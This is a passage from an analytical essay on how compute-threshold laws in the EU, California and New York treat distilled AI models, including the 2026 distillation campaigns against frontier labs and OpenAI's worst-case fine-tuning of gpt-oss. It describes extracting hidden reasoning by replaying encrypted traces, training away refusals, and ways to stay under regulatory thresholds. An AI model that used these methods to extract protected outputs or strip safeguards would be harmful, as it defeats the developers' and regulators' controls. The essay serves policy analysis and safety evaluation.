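By contrast, the study recommends not counting any compute for reusable synthetic data, whether used to train the model that wrote it or to generate the data. Reasoning traces fit this category, though the study does not name them. They are plain text that any model can train on, and DeepSeek used the same examples for R1 and six students. Under this approach, the Llama student's count would include only its base model and fine-tuning, not the 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP used to write the traces.

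The distinction between the two methods is not always clear. In on-policy distillation, the teacher processes text that the student has just written, so the teacher's probabilities depend on the student's current state. In ordinary distillation with soft labels, the teacher processes a fixed text, so a developer could save the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for another student with the same vocabulary. Those saved probabilities would not count under the study's second question, although the study gives soft labels as an example of something that does.

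Erben and colleagues give practical reasons for not counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. A developer may generate ten answers or a hundred to get the one it keeps, so the same example can represent very different amounts of compute. An auditor often can't tell which texts in a dataset came from a model, let alone which model. The paper cites UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed training compute. Erben and colleagues also want to avoid treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. But they concede that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

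The Commission adopted part of this approach. It excludes the teacher's training, as the study does, and public data, for much the same reason. But it counts private data, which brings it closer to the recital. It also treats reused weights differently. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the study's default would be to count only the largest single figure, 10^25. Under the guidelines, the developer should count the training of all the combined weights, which comes to 10^26.

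Under the study's proposal, developers could also skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 percent of total compute, unless the authority asks for it. Distillation like DeepSeek's is far below 20 percent, so a developer would not normally have to itemise it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of this exemption, citing a late training stage that used five orders of magnitude less compute than pretraining but could still improve specific abilities relevant to systemic risk. They would have the authority request the details in such cases.

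### California and New York

American rules on frontier models start at a threshold ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, set it at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the same threshold remains in state law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), it defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses nearly the same definition, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces to the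 Californian law.

The amended text of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to an earlier foundation model. A student model's base training and fine-tuning would both count. The definition does not mention synthetic data or a teacher model. A court might treat a teacher that supplies soft labels during training as part of the training run, but traces written beforehand are hard to fit into any listed item.

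The wording hardly matters for DeepSeek's students, which are far below 10^26 on any count.

If a company downloads a large open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on a rival's reasoning traces, the result is a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But New York places its duties on frontier developers, which it defines as those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, the company is not a frontier developer, because it used only the small amount needed for fine-tuning. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether they are covered, but the definition suggests that most are not, unless their own training is very large.

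Many duties also depend on revenue. Only a large frontier developer, whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, has to publish a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

### New York's distillation clause

For a few months, New York had a rule written specifically for distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a bill the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million.

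The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This covers both soft labels and written traces. But the word "larger" excludes some cases that researchers would call distillation. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained a 32-billion-parameter student on answers from QwQ-32B, a teacher of the same size. Requiring similar capabilities would also have led to disputes, since a student may nearly match its teacher in mathematics but lag well behind elsewhere.

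The $5 million cost floor limited the clause the most. The bill defined compute cost as the price of the final training run at average American cloud rates. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's Llama student took about 4,000 chip-hours, or $8,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes. At that price, $5 million buys 2.5 million hours, which on Nvidia H100 chips running at 38 percent of their peak speed is about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The bill did not specify whether the final training run included training the base model. If it meant only the fine-tuning, practically no student trained on traces would have reached the floor. If it included the base model, the Llama student would have passed the floor easily, because the 7.0 million hours listed for its base would cost $14 million.

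The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 would not have counted as frontier models in any case, because R1 itself had used only about a thirtieth of the operations needed.

The clause would also have missed most companies that distilled someone else's model. The bill's duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have passed the clause's $5 million threshold and produced a frontier model, but it would not have been a large developer unless it had already spent heavily on other frontier models.

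The bill barred those companies from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of misuse or autonomous crime. Deploying included making a model available for others to modify or copy, so the ban applied to open release. The bill also required a company's safety protocol to include tests of whether its model could be used to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Since some distilled students counted as frontier models, a company would have had to consider distillation by others before releasing a teacher.

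Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March. It replaced the original article, removing the distillation clause, the cost thresholds and the ban on deployment at unreasonable risk. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

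New York's regulator will be able to make rules, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum notes that California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions. The amended act requires New York's new oversight office to recommend changes to the law in annual reports from 2028. These reports will give the state a regular chance to reconsider distillation, though restoring the distillation clause would probably take another act.

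### Whether these laws restrict open release

None of these laws makes an open release depend on the result of a test. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks, but doesn't require them to keep the weights private. California and New York deal mainly with disclosure. Under the amended New York act, making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so a frontier developer that releases weights must publish a transparency report by the time of release. A large frontier developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file with the state. Neither requirement gives the regulator authority to decide whether the release is safe.

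The nearest thing to a condition on release in New York is the developer's own safety framework, which must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. If a large developer doesn't follow its framework, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company could therefore be fined under this rule for publishing weights above some level of capability only if it had promised not to. The act calls for security measures only for "unreleased" weights, which suggests that legislators accepted open release as a normal choice.

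The table shows how each rule treats the parts of a distilled model. The two state laws share a row because their definitions are almost identical.

| Rule | Threshold | Base model | Fine-tuning | Synthetic data | Teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | counted | counted | counted if private, including rejected answers | not counted |
| EU, modified models | one third of the base model's compute | used as the yardstick | counted | not counted, unless the base carries systemic risk | not counted |
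| Erben and colleagues (proposal) | 10^26 FLOP | counted | counted | soft labels counted, reusable text not | not counted |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | counted | counted | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| New York bill of June 2025 (replaced) | teacher above 10^26 operations and $100 million, student above $5 million | unclear | counted | not mentioned | decides whether the clause applies, but not added to the student's cost |

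## Adding the teacher's compute to the student's count

No law now in force adds the compute that trained a teacher to the student's count. A teacher-compute rule would add some or all of it. Whoever applied such a rule would have to work through five steps:

1. List the models whose outputs the developer used to train the student.
2. Establish how much compute went into training each of those models.
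3. Decide how much of that compute passes to the student.
4. Add that amount to the student's own count, which consists of its base model, its fine-tuning and the writing of its training data.
5. Compare the total with the threshold.

Lawmakers can settle step 3 by choosing a formula, but steps 1 and 2 depend on facts that the student's developer may not know or may want to hide.

### Five versions of the rule

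The simplest version adds all of the teacher's training compute to the student's. A much weaker version adds only the compute the teacher used to write the training data, which is roughly how the EU treats private synthetic data today. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two alternatives to adding compute. The first gives any student of a teacher above the threshold the same legal status and duties as the teacher, however little compute the student took. The second lowers the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. Lawmakers could also pass on the teacher's status only to students whose own training cost more than a set amount, as New York's 2025 bill did with its $5 million floor.

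These versions give very different results. The table applies them to two of DeepSeek's students and a hypothetical one, using the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In the hypothetical case, a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher with 400 billion active parameters and keeps it private. It then pretrains a student with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and fine-tunes it on a set of the teacher's traces as large as DeepSeek's.

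| Version | Qwen 1.5B, taught by R1 | Llama 70B, taught by R1 | 10B, taught by the private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all of the teacher's compute | 3.50 × 10^24, below | 9.89 × 10^24, too close to call | 5.09 × 10^25, above |
| Add only the cost of writing the data | 1.62 × 10^23, below | 6.56 × 10^24, below | 9.0 × 10^23, below |
| Pass on the teacher's legal status | not covered | not covered | covered |
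| Threshold of 10^24 for distilled models | below | above | below |
| Pass on status if the student cost over $5 million | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Passing the teacher's status on to its students would not cover DeepSeek's students, because training R1 itself took only a third of the threshold compute. The lower threshold does cover the Llama student, but whether a student crosses it depends mostly on the size of the base model. With the 18 trillion pretraining tokens used above for the Qwen models, it would apply to students with more than about 9 billion parameters, regardless of the teacher. The cost floor exempts the hypothetical student because its pretraining would cost only about $1.3 million at $2 a chip-hour.

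### The teacher that never goes on sale

Pistillo and Villalobos argue that two models with the same abilities should face the same duties, whichever technique produced them. They make this point about heavy fine-tuning and extend it to distillation, since a developer that had reached the same level without a teacher would have crossed the threshold. Their examples include Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA, which its developers distilled from a Llama model with 50 times less compute. But Orca's figure doesn't show that distillation can produce equal ability with a tenth of the compute, because small students often match their teachers on some tasks and trail on others.

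They describe two ways around a threshold. A developer can improve a model with a teacher that is also below the threshold. DeepSeek's students fit this pattern, though nothing suggests that the company chose it to avoid a law. A developer can also train what they call an "Incognito" teacher above the threshold and never launch it. In the invented example, writing the traces and fine-tuning the student would cost about $6,000 once the teacher and the base model existed. Because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, the teacher might never be subject to them.

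A teacher-compute rule works best when one company owns both models, because it knows how much compute each took and can't claim ignorance. The authorities still have to learn that the teacher exists. Training the teacher would take about 37 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours at 38 percent utilisation, or five months on 10,000 chips. A company could hardly hide a run of that size from a cloud provider, but it could hide it more easily on its own chips.

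European drafters considered using the teacher's status to reduce the student's duties. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry comment in the German parliament's lobby register, summarises the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under that draft, a company that distilled a model with systemic risk would not have to repeat the safety work for the student if the student kept the original's safeguards and scored no higher than it on leading general benchmarks. The original also had to be on the market already, with its risk assessment complete, so a student of an unreleased teacher would not qualify.

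At the end of 2024, enforcement looked manageable to Pistillo and Villalobos, as fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 above 10^24. They add in a note that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow greatly, and that a team of six made Orca. Fine-tuning poses the same difficulty. They would ignore fine-tuning that uses less than 15 percent of the original compute, partly because regulators could not keep track of more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter Llama used 0.08 percent. Under their two proposals, that training run would be ignored if people had written the examples, but would bring full legal duties if a model above the threshold had written them. The distinction makes sense if the source of the data matters more than the amount of training, but a regulator would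 have to know the source to apply it.

### Closed, public and accidental teachers

A developer that buys answers from a closed model usually can't find out how much compute trained it. The industry comment raises a similar problem with base models. Under the draft rules, the makers of those models would have reported their compute to the authorities, but not to the companies that build on them. Passing on the teacher's legal status instead of its compute would ease this problem, because the student's developer would only need to know whether the teacher was above the threshold. A regulator that held the figures could publish a list of models above the threshold without revealing the figures. If a teacher's developer doesn't report to any regulator, the regulator would need a default assumption, similar to the one the EU uses when a base model's compute is unknown.

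The comment also opposes counting any of the compute behind synthetic data. It argues that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset and have no technical means of isolating the compute behind the part that reaches the final training mixture. The EU avoids this problem by counting everything the teacher generated, including rejected answers. DeepSeek published a figure of 5,000 chip-hours for creating its datasets, so at least one developer had a record from which to estimate this compute. The objection has less force against adding the teacher's training compute, which stays the same however many answers the developer kept. For that, the developer must be able to show which models generated any of the data, which requires a log of sources rather than a count of operations.

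Public datasets may be easier to handle than private ones because their makers often name the teacher. OpenThoughts lists QwQ-32B as its teacher, and several groups have published sets of traces from R1. The EU, however, leaves public synthetic data out of its count. If a rule that added the teacher's full compute copied that exemption, the company in the invented example could publish its private teacher's traces and then train on them as public data. Lawmakers could instead count public data whenever its source is documented, but that would give dataset makers a reason not to name the teacher.

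Some models learn from teachers their developers never chose, as DeepSeek-V3 did when its web data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Read literally, a teacher-compute rule would add the compute of the best-known chatbots to the count for nearly every model pretrained on recent web text. A workable rule would have to cover only deliberate use, and a regulator would then have to prove what a developer intended when it chose a set of web pages.

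A teacher can train a student without supplying text for it to copy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four uses of a stronger model. Developers have it write training data, extract its reasoning, or use it to clean a dataset or grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. When the stronger model cleans data, the student may not train on any text it wrote, and when it grades, the student receives only scores. But judging whether a program has been correctly rewritten in another language takes a very capable model, and the student learns from that judgment. If the rule covered only copied text, a developer could avoid it by switching to grading. If it covered every use, a strong model would count as a teacher even if a company had only used it to remove duplicates from its web pages.

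### Several teachers and chains of students

The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists 12 models as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and 18 for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The longer list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with and without its "thinking" mode, so adding up the training compute of every entry would count that model's pretraining twice.

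There are at least three ways to combine several teachers. Suppose a student learns 90 percent of its tokens from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and 10 percent from one trained with 3 × 10^25:

| Method | Teacher compute passed to the student |
|---|---|
| Add both teachers | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Take the larger teacher only | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Weight each teacher by its share of the tokens | 4.8 × 10^24 |

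Weighting the teachers' compute looks fairest, but a developer could lower the result by adding traces from a weak model. Counting only the larger teacher avoids this problem and resembles the approach that Erben and colleagues suggest for merged models. But then a single example from a strong teacher would add all of that teacher's compute to the student's count, so the rule would need a minimum amount of data. That minimum would be hard to set. Wu and colleagues needed only about 1,000 examples to make a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model far better at mathematics, and a minimum high enough to exclude incidental use would probably exclude a training set that small too.

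A teacher model may itself have been trained on another model's outputs. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can freely distill from the result. Sometimes the chain leads back to the United States. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling itself, then began fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The American agencies accuse Moonshot of training an earlier version, Kimi K2, on data from GPT-4o. Sequoia is an investor with an interest in the market for open models, but it draws a useful distinction between the two cases. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid training rival models on their outputs, whereas Thinking Machines could lawfully use Kimi's.

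If the rule counts only direct teachers, a developer can lower the count by putting a small model between the large teacher and the student. The company in the invented example could use its private teacher to train a 10-billion-parameter model, then use that model to write the data for the student it releases. The direct teacher's total would then be 9 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^25. If the rule counts the whole chain, the totals grow with each generation until most new models' totals include the compute of several frontier models and no longer distinguish one model from another.

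Open models are now strong enough to be the first choice as teachers. In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the result "teacher ambiguity", since developers no longer need access to Claude or GPT and outsiders can't easily tell which model was the teacher. He also suggests that open models may be easier to distill from because developers can modify them.

### Double counting and weak students

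Adding R1's full compute to each of DeepSeek's six students counts it six times. This would be a mistake in an estimate of how much computing the industry uses, but a release threshold uses the count to indicate what one model may be able to do, and a student doesn't learn less because its teacher was also used to train five others. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would be worse, because a developer could then lower each student's share by making more students.

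A more serious problem is that a large teacher doesn't guarantee a capable student. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. If its teacher had been the private model in the invented example, the full-addition rule would have put its total above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with the same duties as a leading closed model. The rule would also do little to distinguish better teachers from worse ones. Training R1 and pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model behind QwQ-32B each took roughly 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP on the figures above, so the rule would treat their students almost alike. But in Guha and colleagues' code and mathematics experiments, QwQ-32B's students scored higher on average than R1's.

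A minimum on the student's own cost exempts weak models, but New York's version shows that it can easily exempt strong ones too. A minimum on the student's size would work better, since larger base models usually make better students. There are exceptions, though: OpenThinker3 matched a student more than four times its size on AIME 2025.

The industry comment also warns that if every modification counts, a minor change could push a model over the threshold, so developers near it might avoid small safety improvements. Adding the teacher's compute would strengthen that incentive. A developer that asked a leading closed model to write a few thousand examples of refusing dangerous requests could have to count all of the closed model's compute. Lawmakers could exempt safety training, but a developer could then describe a general-purpose dataset as safety training, and a regulator would have to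 read the data to challenge that description.

### Adversarial distillation in 2026

All of these versions assume that the developer will name its teachers. In adversarial distillation, the developer has a strong reason not to, because naming them would mean admitting that it broke another company's terms. Outsiders learn about these cases mostly from the companies that own the teachers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request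 metadata, signs in the infrastructure behind the requests and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek's requests included prompts asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer, and tasks in which Claude graded answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for restrictions on chip exports to China, and it has not published the underlying records.

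CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and adds that even a third of this would far exceed the dataset behind R1. But the three companies' shares of the exchanges were very unequal. At the average length the estimate implies, DeepSeek's exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the 4.3 billion in its own distillation set, while MiniMax's would contain well over 100 billion.

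Even these volumes add little to the student's count if the only teacher compute included is the compute used to generate the data. If the teacher had 400 billion active parameters, generating 400 billion tokens would take 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3 percent of the EU's threshold.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory describing distillation as "the critical core" of AI development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, carried out "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data from American models. If they are right, a threshold based on a developer's own spending, like New York's, would not count much of what went into the model.

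Parts of the advisory are imprecise. It dates DeepSeek's activity from late 2024 to mid-2025, and its list of teachers for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which can't have taught the original R1 because they came out after its release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, but a regulator would need to know which version learned from which teacher before adding any compute. The older teachers on the list matter more for the count. If R1 did learn from GPT-4, its students learned indirectly from a model that may have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and a rule that passed legal status down the whole chain could cover them after all.

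On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a different method. OpenAI sends its models' reasoning to the customer's software only in encrypted form. Without breaking the encryption, some of the people behind the campaign copied the encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked a model there to decode it and write it out. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, activity began on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests. OpenAI linked related activity to more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

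OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot and said it could not tell whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the Moonshot link. OpenAI also did not disclose how many attempts succeeded or which models the requests targeted, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The technique is well established. In July, independent researchers extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by passing a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker one from the same company. The companies have since blocked the attack. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had replayed Claude's reasoning in a similar way.

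Some researchers name the teacher model, so only its compute is missing. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, gives the results of a November Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and official documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated with GPT-4o mini, to build 10,750 examples for further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models.

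The university project also shows how much a small dataset can matter under a teacher-compute rule. If Alibaba pretrained the 72-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, the base took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule that added all of the teacher's compute would put the result past 10^25 if the teacher had used more than about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the developers added only 10,750 examples.

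### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic attributes the Chinese companies' progress "in significant part" to abilities extracted from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the official's view and told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

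CNAS argues that capable companies in a competitive market wouldn't keep distilling if it didn't help. But distillation costs so little that even a small benefit would justify it, which weakens this as evidence of a large benefit. Wildeford and Bearman want the United States to sanction the companies, but in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* they call the cost trivial and the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed". They note that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training and don't always improve the resulting model.

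Researchers who build models tend to be more sceptical. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls the effect of distilling frontier models "oversold". It accepts that synthetic data from these models gives a new reasoning model a good start, but argues that losing access probably wouldn't slow Chinese companies much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for large ones with their own data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a reply to Anthropic, suggests "synthetic data" as a better name for most of what people now call distillation.

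Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at today's scale, and nobody outside the companies has the data. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, but either distillation or a decision to put limited resources into commercially useful skills would produce that pattern.

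Small students are easier to judge than the large models in this dispute because researchers can compare them with their base models. For example, the Llama student's large gain on AIME 2024 came from training on its teacher's traces. Any formula that adds the teacher's compute to the student's gives the same figure however much the student learned.

Chinese officials reject the accusations entirely. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless, described distillation as "a common practice" that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, adds that the ministry accused Washington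 of seeking a monopoly over computing power. In private, Chinese officials seem more flexible. An American official told Reuters that at a July meeting in Chengdu, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its model Kimi K3 by distillation, while the American agencies claim that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory. Some Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs, according to a person familiar with the discussions. A rule that counts the teacher's compute would need the same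 distinction.

### Acting on the teacher's release

These difficulties arise because the rule applies to the student, after the teaching. A regulator could instead apply a limit to the teacher. Authorities have some chance of noticing the training of a teacher such as R1, which needs a large group of chips for weeks, but almost no chance of noticing the fine-tuning of its students, which a single eight-chip machine can do.

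Once the teacher's weights are public, anyone can repeat the distillation, which takes little compute, with a different base model, subject or set of questions. DeepSeek's own students are only some of the models that developers can make from R1. A rule might stop a named company from publishing a particular student, but an anonymous developer or one in another country could still make another from the same weights. A limit on students of open teachers can therefore work reliably only if it applies before the teacher's release.

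In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a broader version of this argument. Barnett asks which events would leave governments unable to restrain AI later, and rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up only around one terabyte, so a government could not convince another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it into a harmful one or use it to help build one, and by that definition a teacher's risk includes the risk of its students.

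Barnett would prevent the training of such models, because even a private one can leak or be used in secret. The 2026 campaigns partly support him, since outsiders can train on a teacher's outputs without its weights leaving the company. But the owner of a closed model can still restrict access to it, which is impossible once people run the model on their own machines. OpenAI banned accounts, closed the route by which users replayed hidden reasoning, and ended the July campaign within four weeks.

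One country's limit on releasing teachers would not remove teachers released in another. Thinking Machines turned to a Chinese open model, and other developers could do the same if American companies stopped publishing strong ones. Wildeford and Bearman observe that several AI companies judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what is already available. Each capable open model therefore makes the next one easier to justify. A lasting limit would need agreement among the countries whose companies train strong models, and that agreement would deprive researchers and small companies of the benefits of open ones.

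Compute is also a poor way to decide which teachers to limit. R1's training compute was far below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold now in force, so none of them would have held back its release. A threshold low enough to include R1 would also have included Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama and probably Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen, two of the ordinary models that DeepSeek distilled R1 into. Neither came close to R1 in mathematics before distillation.

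## Measuring the student before release

A student-capability rule tests the finished model instead of counting training operations. But the score depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities, and other people can try harder once the weights are public.

### The rule as a procedure

A regulator, an independent laboratory or the developer itself could apply such a rule in five steps:

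1. Choose the dangerous abilities to test for and set a limit on each.
2. Bring out the most the model can do by removing its refusals, training it further and giving it tools. Researchers call this elicitation.
3. Run the tests.
4. Compare the scores with the limits and with the scores of models that anyone can already download.
5. Decide whether the developer may publish the weights.

Companies mostly agree on which abilities to look for. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously. The researchers worry that this list draws attention away from present harms, including those from smaller, specialised tools. A student fine-tuned for a single subject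 could be such a tool.

Limits are harder to agree on, because testers need a definition they can apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, rates a model's biological ability as High if the model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Testers can't try this directly, so they mostly use harmless stand-ins, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and compare the model's score with that of human experts. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend a safety margin in every limit to allow for estimation errors, and prefer "good, not perfect" limits to none.

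### Why testers have to retrain an open model

A company that sells access to a closed model controls the version customers use, so testing that version makes sense. But users can modify an open model after its release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that earlier developers estimated the harm from open releases by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker can train the refusals away.

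Further training can greatly raise a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. In one test, models write long answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b prepared for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent. A tester who looked only at the first score would have concluded that the model had no ability in this area.

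Others already make these changes to distilled students. Wallace and colleagues cite "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's 8- and 14-billion-parameter students, made by removing the refusals. Distilled students may also have more room to improve than other open models, as the 10-point gain from adding reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student suggests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

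OpenAI followed nearly the whole procedure before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model is larger than any of DeepSeek's students, but the method would work on a student too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High ability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

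Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated an attacker with skilled engineers, a good reinforcement learning system and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they ran extra reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its score on benchmarks such as GPQA.

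For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, using a mixture of public and in-house biology questions. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind experts at debugging laboratory protocols. The researchers therefore had o3, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had released four months earlier, insert mistakes into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. The table compares the trained model with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with the open models DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

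| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Free response | Long written answers on the stages of creating a threat | 20% | worse | no clear difference |
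| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in 52 unpublished protocols | set by 12 experts with doctorates | worse | clearly better |

The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with web access.

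Extra training barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest problems that involve breaking into a program or system to find hidden text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges held out from training. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

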